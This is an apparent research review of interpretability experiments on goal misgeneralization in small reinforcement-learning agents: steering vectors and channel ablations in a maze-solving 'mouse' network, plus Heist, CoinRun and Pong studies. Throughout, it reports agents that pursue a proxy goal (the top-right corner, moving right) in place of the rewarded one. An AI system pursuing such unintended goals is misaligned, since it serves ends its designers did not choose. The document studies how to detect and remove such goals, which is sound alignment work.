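A skill can also look intact because no test requires it. A mouse that can no longer move left will still do well in mazes where the route leads only up and right. *RealControlBench* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) scores steering success and preserved ability separately, and reports a comparable case in the language model Qwen3-8B. One steering method did slightly better than written instructions at getting the model to decide correctly whether to use a tool (42.00% against 40.50%), but worse at the steps that followed (16.25% against 24.50%), which a test of the decision alone would have missed.

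Grant and colleagues show that an edit can also cause harm in some contexts but not others. In their hand-built network, an edited input produced the intended answer while a separate context signal was below 0.75. Above 0.75, it produced a third answer, which the context signal could normally cause only at 1 or higher. Experimenters can't test every context, so the best they can do is vary the levels widely, including routes in every direction, dead ends and all the game's hazards.

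### The predictions of 2023

*Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results*, by Alex Turner (pen name TurnTrout), invited readers to forecast the maze team's results before the team published them in 2023. Turner led the team, which had already finished a first round of experiments. Its members recorded their own predictions during that round.

One question was whether the team could change activations so that the mouse reached the cheese 50, 70, 90 or 99% less often, without making it reach the corner more than 25% less often. These reductions are proportional, so if the mouse had reached the corner in 50% of mazes, that rate could fall to 37.5%. Only mazes where the mouse had to choose between the cheese and the corner at some point counted. The trivial method of replacing a layer's activations with those produced when the cheese is in the corner of the same maze was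 not allowed.

Meeting such a threshold would show that one goal can be weakened without weakening another much. But this edit weakens the intended goal, the cheese, and preserves the proxy, the corner. Removing the corner goal might be harder, particularly if the same signals help the mouse find its way. The threshold is also a weak test of skill. Suppose the mouse reaches the cheese in 50 of 100 mazes, the corner in 40 and neither in 10. An edit that reduces the first two numbers to 5 and 30 meets the 90% threshold, although the mouse now reaches neither in 65 mazes. A mouse that just could not see the cheese would also pass. Failing the threshold would be ambiguous too, since the team might have edited the wrong activations.

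Readers also estimated the probability that the network's shards are "roughly disjoint from the rest of agent capabilities", a question closer to entanglement. A shard is a learned influence on decisions that becomes active in certain contexts. The example was an edit that sends the mouse to a chosen place without affecting its general ability to solve mazes. The question set no threshold for how reliably the edit had to steer the mouse or how much of its maze-solving ability had to remain. Answers ranged from about 12% to 80%, and one of these readers had already discussed the results with the team. The reader who answered 12% gave probabilities of 92, 85, 70 and 55% for the four reductions in cheese-getting, so evidently didn't think that meeting those thresholds would show that goals and skills are separate. The same reader made an exception for edits to where the mouse perceives the cheese,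 which change what it sees rather than what it pursues. Mini and colleagues later retargeted the mouse, though it was harder to steer to some squares than to others.

### Agents and devices

The test that Langosco and colleagues used to tell a misdirected agent from a lost one takes its method from Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*. It starts from even odds that a path came from an agent pursuing a goal or from a device reacting by fixed rules. If A is the average probability of the path over all the agents under consideration, and D is the average over all the devices, then

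P(agent | path) = A / (A + D).

Langosco and colleagues applied this to a 20-by-20 grid in which every accessible square was a possible goal. For each goal, they considered agents that step along a shortest route with probability 1 − ε and take a different step otherwise, and averaged over all values of ε from 0 to 1 to allow for clumsy agents. A device also makes occasional errors, but it reacts only to what is directly in front of it: an empty square, a wall, the start or the goal.

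The misdirected policy's path to the old goal position had a negative log probability of 14.1 under the agent explanation and 30 under the device explanation, where lower means more probable. The agent explanation made the path about eight million times as probable. The lost policy moved at random for 50 steps unless it came across its old route, which it then followed. Its figures were 72 under the agent explanation and 69 under the device explanation, slightly in favor of a device. A policy that found the goal wherever it was had figures of 10.5 and 30.5, so the method classed it as an agent, just like the misdirected policy. A further step distinguishes those two by calculating how probable each goal is given the path.

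That further step could be useful if, for example, an edit made a mouse head for the bottom-right corner. Counting only visits to the cheese and the top-right corner would make the mouse look lost, but this calculation could identify its new destination and show that it was skilled at getting there.

The method is less useful for judging how much skill remains. Orseau and colleagues tested a path that took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away, and the method still classed the path as an agent's with near certainty. An edit could therefore almost double the length of a mouse's routes without changing the classification. The method also classed a path that followed walls as a device's, though following one wall eventually leads to every square of a maze without loops. A mouse left with only this ability after an edit would still find the cheese, but the method would no longer class it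 as an agent.

The method also can't locate a goal inside the network, because it uses only behavior. Orseau and colleagues give the example of the policy network of AlphaGo, the Go-playing program. This network merely reacts to the current position, but "it wants to win" is a far simpler description of it than a list of its weights. A high probability of being an agent therefore means that a goal explains the behavior well, not that the network stores one. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that it is hard, with internal tests as well as behavioral ones, to tell a goal from a more finely specified version of it, such as the top-right region of a maze and its exact corner. If an experimenter removed the signals for the exact corner, the mouse might still head for the region.

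## What happened when researchers edited a maze agent's goals?

Research on editing an agent's goals by changing its internals largely begins with the simulated mouse. Mini and colleagues took a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained and changed its activations as it ran, without retraining it. Their edits made the mouse ignore the cheese and still travel to the corner. None made it ignore the corner, which a test of entanglement between the proxy goal and skill would require.

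### An agent with two goals

Langosco and colleagues had trained 15 maze networks that differed in where the cheese could appear during training. For the first network, the cheese was always in the top-right square, and for the second, it could be anywhere in the two-by-two block at the top right. The block grew by one square per side for each network, up to fifteen by fifteen. Mini and colleagues mostly studied the fifth network. It has 15 convolutional layers and no memory of earlier steps, so each move depends only on the current image of the maze. The mouse always starts at the bottom left, and the mazes have no loops, so exactly one shortest route connects any two squares.

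The fifth network is a fairly favorable case for telling the two goals apart. The first network only had to reach one square, but the fifth got no reward for going to the top-right region unless it also found the cheese there. Training therefore favored representing the cheese's position separately from the corner, if only over a small area.

To find out when the mouse chooses which goal, Mini and colleagues ran it in 10,000 random mazes. They kept the 5,239 in which the cheese lay outside the training region and the routes to the cheese and the corner parted somewhere. They call the place where the routes part the decision square. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of these mazes, so someone who always predicted "cheese" would be right 71.4% of the time. A logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of measurements into a probability, was right 82.4% of the time using only three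 distances:

- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right corner
- the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese
- the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese

The mouse was less likely to take the cheese as each distance increased. Leaving out the first distance reduced the accuracy to 75.9%, while leaving out either of the others reduced it by less than one percentage point.

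An agent that maximized its reward would care only about the number of steps to the cheese, because it can't walk through walls, but the mouse also seems to respond to the cheese's straight-line distance. The cheese attracts it more strongly near the corner, so the two goals are distinct but not independent. Mini and colleagues first reported online that the mouse made a four-square detour for the cheese in one maze but would not make a two-square detour in another, where the cheese was farther from the corner.

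### Eleven channels that follow the cheese

The team moved the cheese around to see what changed in the 128 channels of a layer about halfway through the network. In 11 channels, a patch of positive activations moved with the cheese. Channel 55, for example, is positive where the cheese is and mostly negative everywhere else.

If these channels affect the mouse only by encoding the cheese's position, swapping their activations between mazes with the cheese in the same place should make no difference, even if the walls differ. Activations from a maze with the cheese elsewhere should make the mouse behave as if the cheese had moved. Mini and colleagues tested this in 200 mazes by replacing the 11 channels' activations with those from another maze and checking whether the most probable action at the decision square changed. It changed in 40% of cases when the two mazes had the cheese in different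 places, and in 11% when they had it in the same place. The mouse tended to go to the cheese position encoded by the replacement activations if it was near the corner and to ignore it if it was far from the corner, much as it ignores real cheese that far away.

The 11% shows that the channels also carry something other than the cheese's position, and a second measurement suggests that it is not negligible. The team calculated how much resampling changed the action probabilities in 30 mazes, averaged over every open square.

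| Channels resampled | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| The 11 cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 other channels, chosen at random | 0.60% | 0.54% |

Only the cheese-tracking channels had a larger effect when the cheese's position varied, but about 70% of their effect remained when it did not. The rest must come from other differences between the mazes, which could include the walls, so these channels may carry a little of the information the mouse uses to navigate. Mini and colleagues would have expected a stronger result if the channels carried only the cheese's position. They suspect they picked channels that strongly influence behavior in general. The average also gives a corridor with only one sensible move the same weight as a junction where the mouse has to choose.

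Earlier, a member of the team had set channel 55 to zero and looked at the mouse's behavior in dozens of mazes. Cheese-seeking became slightly but reliably weaker, and nothing else visibly changed. This would be expected if channel 55 carried part of a goal and no skill, but the evidence is a visual impression, and seeking cheese is the intended goal rather than a proxy.

### Subtracting the cheese

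A stronger edit used a steering vector. Suppose the layer had just two activations, which are (1, 3) when the cheese is in the maze and (0, 2) when the same maze has no cheese. The "cheese vector" is the difference:

(1, 3) − (0, 2) = (1, 1).

Suppose the mouse is later somewhere else, the cheese is still in view, and the activations are (0, 0). Subtracting the cheese vector makes them (−1, −1), and the remaining layers calculate the action from those numbers. The real vector has one entry for every activation in the layer.

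Mini and colleagues calculated the vector once per maze, with the mouse at the starting square, and subtracted it at every step. This must work at the starting square, because (1, 3) − (1, 1) gives (0, 2), exactly the activations of a maze without cheese. It may not work at other squares, since the activations also depend on where the mouse is.

The edit worked in most of 100 test mazes. At the decision square, the median probability of moving toward the cheese fell from 0.81 to 0.03. The move toward the corner became more likely, while the probability of other moves, such as turning back or standing still, hardly changed. A mouse that had lost its ability to navigate would have spread its choices over all of these moves. The probability of moving toward the cheese fell by 96%, but this measures a single choice at a junction, whereas the thresholds that Turner, under the name TurnTrout, had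 asked readers to forecast concerned how often the mouse obtained the cheese.

As a control, the team added random numbers of about the same size as the cheese vector's entries. In the maze they showed, the mouse's preferred moves no longer formed a coherent route anywhere, so the cheese vector does something more specific than disturb the network. But this control is harsher than the cheese vector, because random numbers spread over the whole grid would also disturb the signals for distant walls. The cheese vector leaves those signals alone, since convolutional layers pass information only a short distance at a time and, halfway through the network, the cheese can have affected only the activations near it. A fairer control would have added noise only where the cheese vector has large entries.

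The team first thought the vector represented a general desire for cheese. If so, adding it should have made the mouse seek cheese more, but doing so had almost no effect. Peli Grietzer, a co-author, suggested that subtracting the vector instead stops the network from detecting cheese at one particular location. Adding the vector would signal cheese to the later layers at a location where they already register it, so nothing would change.

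This explanation also predicts that a cheese vector from one maze should work in another only if the cheese is in about the same place, and it does work if the cheese has moved by no more than about two squares. A second prediction is that the edited mouse should behave exactly like an unedited mouse in a maze with no cheese. The two were indistinguishable in some mazes but differed in a few, so the explanation is only a good approximation. It also fits some networks better than others. Turner tried the method on the other 14 networks and found that subtracting the vector worked on nearly all of those that ever went out of their way for cheese. In the sixth network, however, adding the vector did increase cheese-seeking in the one maze he describes.

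If the edit made the mouse unable to detect the cheese, that would explain why it could still navigate the maze. The mouse needs to detect walls to find its way, but it needs to detect cheese only to go to it. The edit would then harm navigation no more than removing the cheese would, and researchers would learn little from it about what happens when an agent detects an object but no longer pursues it.

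### Adding the corner, and failing to subtract it

Every maze has a top-right corner, so an experimenter can't compare mazes with and without one. Turner instead used Grietzer's observation that the mouse was more strongly drawn to the top right if the maze had an open path all the way to the extreme corner of the grid. He opened such a path in a copy of a maze, then subtracted the original maze's activations from the copy's to get the "top-right vector". His first attempt worked, though he had given it a 30% chance.

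Adding the vector made the mouse more likely to go to the corner. In one maze, the unedited mouse headed for a dead end on the right-hand side, well below the corner. With the vector added, it went all the way up to the corner. (The unedited mouse stops short in several mazes, so "go to the top-right corner" is only a rough description of its proxy goal.) Adding half the vector had a small effect in this maze, and the mouse still behaved sensibly with five or ten times the vector. At twenty times, it favored moving down or left almost everywhere, which probably reflects general damage to the network. In some small mazes, the vector had no effect.

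Turner's team also combined the two edits, which they had thought might interfere with each other because both change the same layer. When they subtracted the cheese vector and added the top-right vector, the mouse ignored the cheese and went to the extreme corner.

Subtracting the top-right vector had practically no effect, even on how likely the mouse was to go to the corner. "I wish I knew why," Turner wrote. The subtraction was the closest the team came to removing the proxy goal, but the goal remained, so the experiment can't show whether the mouse's skill depends on it.

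The way Turner made the vector may partly explain the failure. The vector records what changes when a path to the extreme corner opens up, which may differ from what draws the mouse to the corner in an ordinary maze. Suppose a corner signal has a strength of 3 in an ordinary maze and 4 in the altered copy. The vector then contains a corner signal of 1, and subtracting it leaves 2, which may still be enough to determine the mouse's choice at every junction. Subtracting three times the vector would cancel the signal, but it would also subtract three times everything else in the vector, including the signals for the open path. The team tried other multiples of both vectors, and none made an appreciable difference, so this can't be the whole explanation.

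Subtracting the vector may also fail because most of it consists of signals for the open path, which an ordinary maze lacks. If an activation for "open path here" is at 0 and the edit lowers it to −1, the ReLU at the start of the next block of layers turns it back into 0. Some information about negative values gets past that block by another route, so the subtraction may not be lost entirely. Similar reasoning would explain why adding the cheese vector does nothing. The later layers already register the cheese, just as they already register that an ordinary maze has no open path, so neither edit would give them new information.

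Projecting out a corner direction would be a better test than subtracting a fixed vector, because it removes however much of the signal is present on each screen. The experimenter would first have to find a direction that represents the corner goal and not just the presence of an extra corridor.

Turner also asked why the vector works in mazes other than the one it comes from. The vector from one large maze drew the mouse to the corner in another. In a third, it made the mouse tend to go up and then right, which didn't quite lead to the corner. These results suggest that the pull toward the corner isn't highly entangled with information about where the walls are, because otherwise a vector from one maze should be useless or harmful in a maze with different walls. A vector from a very small maze made the mouse navigate competently to the middle of a large one. This is likely because the game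 places small mazes in the middle of the image and fills the space around them with wall. The top-right corner of a small maze is therefore near the center of the image, and the vector seems to mark that place.

These transfers are good evidence that the network can take in a destination signal from outside and use its existing skill to navigate there. They are weaker evidence about whether the existing goal signals can be removed without damaging that skill. An added signal may reach the route-finding layers without harming them even if the network uses its existing signals both to represent the goal and to guide the route.

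### Steering with a single activation

Mini and colleagues also used the channels that track the cheese to redirect the mouse. Each channel's grid covers the whole maze, so every activation corresponds roughly to a place in it. They set one activation in channel 55 to 5.5, far above the values that real cheese produces, and left the other 32,767 activations in the layer unchanged. The mouse often went to the corresponding place and ignored the real cheese.

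To measure how well this worked, they removed the cheese from the maze, targeted each open square in turn, and calculated how probable the moves along the direct route to it were. If the route has t steps and the mouse takes the correct step with probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₜ, the score is

P = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₜ)^(1/t).

This is a geometric mean, which makes short and long routes comparable. In 13-by-13 mazes, editing channel 55 gave an average score of 0.647 across all open squares. Setting the corresponding activation to 1.0 in all 11 channels raised the average to 0.695. Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit, so the network must also register cheese in ways the team did not find.

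These scores are per-step probabilities, not success rates. A mouse that took the correct step with a probability of 0.647 every time would complete a ten-step route without an error in about 1.3% of attempts, and with 0.695 in about 2.6%. It would often still arrive, because it can correct its mistakes, but the scores don't count those arrivals.

A lost mouse can also get the same score as one that is going somewhere else. Suppose a mouse takes nine steps of a ten-step route with a probability of 0.95 each, but takes the correct branch at one junction with a probability of only 0.001 because it prefers the way to the corner. Its score is 0.48. A mouse that wandered aimlessly and took the correct step about half the time would score about the same.

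This ambiguity matters because retargeting worked much better for some squares than for others. When the team edited the seven most effective channels, the score was about 0.9 for squares on the route from the start to the top-right corner, but below 0.3 for squares about 25 steps off that route. The edit still made the mouse more likely to reach distant squares. One author guessed, without measuring, that in the largest mazes the mouse would reach the top-left corner about 50% of the time and the bottom-right corner about 14% of the time.

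The corner goal may compete with the edit, since the farther a target is from the path to the corner, the more the mouse has to move away from the corner to reach it. Alternatively, the mouse's skill may itself be tied to going to the top right, which would be a form of entanglement. The mouse would then navigate less well in other directions, whatever its goal.

The available evidence mostly favors competition. When retargeting failed, the mouse usually went to its old destination at the top right, which a lost mouse would not do. The unedited mouse also reached the cheese in most mazes where it was off the route to the corner, so the mouse can evidently navigate elsewhere. But it reached the cheese less often the farther the cheese was from the corner, which both explanations predict. Removing the corner goal and then repeating the retargeting would distinguish them. Distant targets should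 become easier to reach if only competition were at work, but harder if the skill depended on the corner signal.

Retargeting did not badly damage the mouse's navigation, though Mini and colleagues point out that it could have. In training, the cheese was never more than a few squares from the corner, so the network could have used the cheese as a landmark for locating the corner. An edit that put the cheese on the left in channel 55, while channel 88 still had it on the right, might then have badly disrupted navigation. The team also replaced all of channel 55 with an artificial grid that was slightly negative everywhere except at the target. Although the grid contained no trace of the walls, retargeting worked about as well as before, with a slightly weaker pull toward the real cheese. The mouse therefore does not seem to need any information about the walls that channel 55 may normally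 carry.

That is the study's clearest evidence against entanglement, but it concerns the intended goal rather than the proxy goal. The only goal that any edit weakened was the pursuit of cheese. The edits aimed at the corner either strengthened the proxy goal or had no effect. The mouse's remaining skill also showed mainly in trips to the corner, with the corner goal intact. If the signals that draw the mouse to the corner also help it get around walls, none of these experiments would have removed that help.

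### Belief or motive?

After the results appeared online, a reader asked why the team described channel 55 as part of the mouse's motivation to seek cheese, when it might just encode a belief about where the cheese is. Moving the cheese should change the mouse's belief about its location but not its desire for it, and the channel does change when the cheese moves.

One author replied that "cheese-seeking motivation" was shorthand for whatever part of the computation draws the mouse toward a place that moves with the cheese. On this view, channel 55 is part of the motivation even though it only registers a location, because any motivation, examined closely enough, breaks down into operations that don't look like motivation. Another reply noted that several channels encode the cheese's position, but each seems to trigger cheese-seeking under slightly different conditions. For instance, editing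 channel 88 had much the same effect as editing channel 55, while editing channel 42 affected the mouse only in certain parts of the maze. If the channels merely supplied a shared belief, one might expect them to be interchangeable.

The reader accepted much of this but doubted that editing beliefs would reliably control a more capable agent. An agent that makes complicated plans may respond unpredictably to a false belief, and no false belief about an object's position corresponds to an instruction like putting the red balls in the blue basket. The author agreed it would probably not be practical and said the team was more interested in how training produces such goals.

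For entanglement, what the edit removes matters more than the choice of word. If channel 55 supplies a location, switching it off doesn't affect the machinery that turns locations into routes, or any tendency to go to cheese once it is detected, so it is unsurprising that the agent keeps its skill. Some results fit this reading well. When the team replaced the cheese channels' activations with those from a maze where the cheese was far from the corner, the mouse ignored that location, just as it ignores real cheese that far from the corner. So the channels seem to feed into a later step that determines whether the mouse pursues the cheese, and none of the edits isolated that step.

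Another reader suggested a way to find where the network begins to choose its moves. Removing the cheese from the image would make the mouse behave as if there were no cheese. Subtracting the cheese vector from an early layer should have the same effect, as long as the network is still only identifying what is in the image. At some later layer, the subtraction should stop having this effect, which would mark where the choice of moves has begun. The team had tried subtracting the vector at every available layer, but only to pick one that looked interesting for further study.

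Hiding the target is also a much less promising way to remove the proxy goal. Cheese is a separate object in the image, so a mouse that can't detect it can still detect every wall. The corner is only a position in the maze, and the arrangement of walls and passages around it makes it reachable. A network that could no longer detect the passages at the top right would lose the corner as a destination, along with part of the map it needs to reach anything else there.

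## Do the same channels carry the proxy goal and the route?

Mini and colleagues changed activations about halfway through the maze network. In July 2023 a follow-up study, *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network*, examined the same network's last convolutional layer. Some channels in that layer have high values when the mouse is about to move in a particular direction, whether that direction leads to the cheese or to the corner. This is the clearest case so far of one signal serving both the proxy goal and route-finding. But the study switched off such a channel only in mazes where the mouse seldom needed it.

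### Two mazes and one wall

The author built two mazes that differ by a single wall. To reach the cheese, the mouse has to go up in one and right in the other. Any part of the network with the same activations in both mazes can't decide between the two moves. The largest effect was in channel 121 of the last convolutional layer, which feeds the two fully connected layers that produce the action probabilities. The channel's activations come out of a ReLU and are never negative, so the author added them up. The sum was 36.7 when the mouse had to go up and 1.9 when it had to go right. Rotating the pair gave six more mazes, and the sum was 35.3 in the one where the route led up and at most 10.4 in the other five.

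Channel 121 activates strongly only around the mouse. This fits a signal for the next move better than a signal for a destination. A destination signal should appear at the destination, as it does in the cheese-tracking channels halfway through the network.

The author listed the ten channels with the largest effects, and all seemed to stand for directions. Channel 73 means "right", 112 "left" and 123 "down". Channel 21 means "down or left", with sums between 22.8 and 34.5 in the four mazes where the route went in one of those directions and below 1 in the other four. Only channels 121 and 73 have been checked in random mazes, where both kept their meaning. The author also wondered whether the channels are this clean because the game puts walls and corridors on a regular grid.

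### The same signal on the way to the corner

The next test used the largest mazes, 25 by 25 squares, with the mouse at the decision square, where the two routes split. The author kept only mazes in which the channel's sum was above 30. There were 1,000 mazes of each kind for channel 121, and the table gives percentages.

| Channel and position of the cheese | Cheese that way, mouse goes | Corner that way, mouse goes | Cheese that way, mouse doesn't go | Corner that way, mouse doesn't go |
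|---|---|---|---|---|
| 121 ("up"), cheese in the training region | 99.5 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 121 ("up"), cheese elsewhere | 34.7 | 60.4 | 4.4 | 0.5 |
| 73 ("right"), cheese in the training region | 98 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 73 ("right"), cheese elsewhere | 33 | 65 | 0 | 2 |

When the cheese was in the training region, a high value in either channel almost always pointed to it. When the cheese was elsewhere, a high value in channel 73 pointed to the corner about twice as often as to the cheese, and the mouse still went right in 98% of cases. With a high value in channel 121, it went up in 95% of cases. The later layers evidently respond to a high value in the same way whether it points to the cheese or the corner.

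The author cautions that the contrast between the two kinds of maze is probably exaggerated, because decision squares in the training-type mazes are closer to the cheese and the corner. Selecting mazes with cheese outside the top-right region also affects the results, because that cheese tends to be lower down or farther left. At many decision squares, "up" and "right" will therefore lead to the corner more often than to the cheese, whatever the network does. For the same reason, a high value in a "down" or "left" channel should mostly point to the cheese. So the 60% and 65% don't measure how strongly the two channels favor the corner.

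Channel 121 sometimes pushes the mouse toward the cheese rather than the corner. In 4.4% of the mazes with cheese elsewhere, the channel's activation was high and the cheese was upward, but the mouse went another way, presumably toward the corner. Other parts of the network must have outweighed the channel. Switching it off in those mazes would remove a push toward the cheese.

The proxy goal is also more than a habit of going up. Trim and Grayston (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, examined a maze network from the same family. In one maze without cheese, the mouse went up with a probability of more than 80%. In another, where it could go up but the route to the corner led left, it went left with a probability of 96%. These results come from only two mazes, but they suggest that the network computes a route to the corner before it selects a direction.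 The direction channels would then carry the result of that computation for either goal.

### Switching off "up"

To test whether channel 121 makes the mouse go up, the author set it to zero and ran the mouse through 1,000 mazes with the cheese in the bottom-right corner. The mouse starts at the bottom left, so it rarely needs to go up to reach the cheese, and a signal for "up" will more often send it the wrong way. The mazes were 15 by 15 squares because the unedited mouse hardly ever reaches cheese in the bottom-right corner of a 25-by-25 maze.

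| | Unedited mouse found the cheese | Unedited mouse did not |
|---|---|---|
| Edited mouse found the cheese | 36.6% | 15.7% |
| Edited mouse did not | 3.5% | 42.2% |

The unedited and edited mouse both found the cheese in 36.6% of the mazes. Only the edited mouse found it in another 15.7%, and only the unedited mouse in another 3.5%, so the edit raised the success rate by 12.2 percentage points, from 40.1% to 52.3%. (The four cells add up to only 98%, but even if the missing 2% were all losses, the gains would be almost three times as large as the losses.) A split of 157 mazes gained and 35 lost is far too lopsided to be chance, so the channel influences where the mouse goes.

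It is less clear how much of the proxy goal the edit removed. The table shows only whether the mouse reached the cheese, so the mouse may have gone to the top-right corner in some of the 42.2% of mazes where both versions failed, and got stuck in others. At least three other channels in the author's top ten also represent "up", alone or combined with another direction, and may have kept steering the mouse upward.

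The 3.5%, about 9% of the mazes that the unedited mouse had solved, could be a first sign of lost skill. Some routes along the bottom of a maze climb for a few squares to get around a wall, and a mouse without its main "up" signal might fail there. But if the mouse sampled its actions at random from its policy, two runs of the same unedited network would also get different results in some mazes. Checking whether the lost mazes had more upward stretches than the others would help decide between these explanations.

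### The test that is missing

The result fits two accounts of channel 121, since both predict that zeroing it helps when the cheese is at the bottom right. The channel may mean only "up", so that zeroing it makes the mouse less inclined to climb toward the corner, or it may carry only the corner goal and no part of the route, in which case zeroing it would help just as much.

Placing the cheese in the top-left corner would distinguish a corner signal from an "up" signal, because the mouse would have to go up but away from its proxy goal. Removing a pure corner signal should then increase the mouse's success, and removing an "up" signal should reduce it. Similarly, if channel 73 represents "right", zeroing it should help the mouse when the cheese is at the top left and hinder it when the cheese is at the bottom right. Both results together would be strong evidence that these channels carry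 directions, which the mouse needs for any destination.

The experimenter would also have to run the edited mouse in mazes of the training type, where nearly every route leads up and right, and count trips to both the corner and the cheese. None of this requires new methods. The study's code, *Mouse-in-the-maze experiments* by johny-b, includes a script that compares runs of the original and edited networks. *Bilinear Convolution Decomposition for Causal RL Interpretability* (2024) measured skill after ablation in a different maze agent, which kept its full performance with only two filters left for each output channel. Nobody seems to have published such a test for channel 121, or a repeat of the original ablation.

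Zeroing may not be the best edit for this purpose. In the author's first pair of mazes, channel 121 had a sum of 36.7 for "up" and 1.9 for "right", so a sum of zero is close to the normal value for "not up". On the scale of Ahmad and colleagues, zeroing the channel when the route leads up is a dose of −1.1, slightly more than the full opposite signal. The edit therefore supplies "not up" on every screen, as well as removing information about when to go up. If the mouse then failed to reach cheese at the top left, this constant signal might be the reason. Setting the channel midway between its high and low readings would be a fairer test of whether the mouse can manage without it.

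### Zeroing sixteen channels

The author also simultaneously zeroed the 16 channels that seemed most important in the original pair of mazes. In the one maze shown, the mouse's preferred moves changed a great deal, but it still went to the cheese rather than the corner. The author concluded only that the network spreads its information over many channels.

The experiment may not support even that. The author points out that zero is a natural value for channels like 121 and 21, which are often close to it, but not for some of the others. Channel 7, for example, ranges from about 20 to 55. Setting it to zero puts it about 20 below the lowest value that the later layers normally receive, a gap more than half as wide as the channel's normal range. Some of the changes in the mouse's moves could be the result of such abnormal values. And because the unedited mouse was not heading for the corner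 in this maze, the example can't show whether the 16 channels are needed for the proxy goal.

### Earlier layers may still keep them apart

If the missing tests showed that removing channel 121 weakens the mouse's tendency to head for the corner and also makes it worse at going up, the channel would be entangled by the definition used here. But this would be unsurprising in a channel so close to the output, because any agent that can go up needs some signal for going up, wherever it is heading. An earlier layer might still represent the corner as a destination, and an experimenter could remove that representation without changing the direction signals.

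A later study of another game lends this some support. *How Does an Agent with Multiple Goals Choose a Target?*, a summary of a master's thesis at the University of Cape Town, examines an agent trained on Heist, a maze game in which it collects a blue, a green and a red key in that order and then a gem. The author trained linear classifiers on each layer to predict which object the agent was after and which direction it should take. In the third of five convolutional layers, the classifiers were 99.3% accurate for the object and 63.6% for the direction. In the second fully connected layer, they were 76.8% accurate for the object and 67.3% for the direction. So the target is easiest to read before the agent's move is settled, although the two kinds of information overlap in most layers.

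The Heist agent uses the same channels for different targets. When different objects were placed at the end of the same corridor, the same channels responded, and their activations rose and fell together at different overall levels. The agent normally went to the blue key first in 93% of runs. Raising every activation in the fourth convolutional layer by 4.8 made it go to the green key first in 94% of runs, and it still found its way there. Evidently, two goals can share channels while the choice between them remains adjustable, so a channel that responds to both the cheese and the corner doesn't by itself show that removing one goal must damage the rest. However, the keys were all part of the trained task, and the edit replaced one target with another instead of removing it.

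### Is the corner goal a leftover?

In a footnote, the author offers "a wild guess" about why the direction channels point to the corner even though only cheese brought reward. In this account, the mouse first learned to go to the top-right corner, then began to adjust toward the cheese. Training ended once it reached the cheese every time, and by then the old goal had weakened but not disappeared.

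The first half of this guess has some support from a simpler task. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, trained agents to find cheese in an open grid with walls only around the edge. The cheese was in the top-left corner in 30 to 60% of episodes, depending on the run, and could be anywhere in the other episodes. Early in training, the agents typically moved up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese was. Many then headed for the corner and took the cheese only if it lay on a shortest route there. Finally, the agents went straight to the cheese. The shifts between stages were abrupt, and some agents skipped the middle stage.

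The second half is harder to support. Elliott and colleagues argue that such a transition can replace an agent's underlying algorithm instead of refining it, so the old goal may not survive. Their finished agents went more or less directly to the cheese wherever it was. But they had trained with cheese all over the grid, so any remaining tendency to head for the corner would have reduced their reward. The maze agent never found cheese outside its five-by-five region during training, which would have done much less to remove that tendency.

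Old goals can outlast new training. Brown and Young trained 96 agents on one object and then on a second, for three million steps each. The agents remained somewhat attracted to features of the first object, even those the second object lacked. But the first object was absent from the second stage, so the agents could never lose reward by pursuing it. By contrast, every maze the mouse trained in had the corner.

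Another, simpler possibility is that the corner goal stayed useful throughout training, because heading for the corner was right for most of every route. A fully trained mouse could use the corner to cross the maze and the sight of the cheese only for the last few squares. If so, removing the corner goal should make the mouse fail even in mazes of the training type, whereas removing a leftover goal could do little harm there. Recording the direction channels at intervals during training would show whether they first pointed to the corner and only later to the cheese.

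## What did edits and altered games show in CoinRun and Pong?

In the maze, an agent can use a signal for "right" to reach the corner and many other places. In CoinRun, where the agent runs past the coin to the end of the level, the proxy goal may be just a tendency to move right. The cleanest known edit of a CoinRun agent removed its ability to see one kind of hazard without changing that tendency. In Pong, researchers altered the game instead of the network, and agents that usually won could no longer return most balls.

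### Blinding an agent to buzzsaws

In 2020, Jacob Hilton and colleagues trained a CoinRun agent for about 2 billion steps, until it failed fewer than 1% of levels. They then searched its network for signals that represented particular objects. They focused on the third of its five convolutional layers, which has 32 channels, because they found the other layers much harder to interpret.

They began by estimating how much each activation in that layer contributed to the critic's value estimate. To do this, they multiplied each activation by the estimate's average sensitivity to it as all the activations were raised together from zero to their actual values. They used an average because the sensitivity can change as activations grow. They then condensed the contributions from a few thousand screens into a handful of directions, and labeled each direction by looking at the screens that produced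 the strongest responses. One direction responded to buzzsaws, another to coins and another to enemies moving left. Each consisted almost entirely of a single channel.

Hilton and colleagues blinded the agent to buzzsaws by changing the next layer's weights to project out the buzzsaw direction, so that layer received no signal along that direction from any part of the screen. They did the same for left-moving enemies in a second copy of the network. Each version played 10,000 levels, and the table shows the percentage it failed, by cause.

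| | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several causes or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Edited to miss buzzsaws | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Edited to miss left-moving enemies | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
| Original agent, invisible buzzsaws | 32.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The buzzsaw edit made buzzsaw failures about 34 times as common and did not increase any other kind of failure. The enemy edit looks less precise because collisions with right-moving enemies became eight times as common. But enemies can turn around, so the agent may have failed to detect some of these enemies while they were still moving left.

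In the last row, the buzzsaws were invisible, which shows the effect of complete blindness to them. Invisibility raised buzzsaw failures by 31.83 percentage points, while the edit raised them by 12.39, or 39% as much. Repeating the edit on further directions brought this to about 50%, but Hilton and colleagues could not go further without harming the agent's other abilities. They concluded that the network has other ways of detecting buzzsaws.

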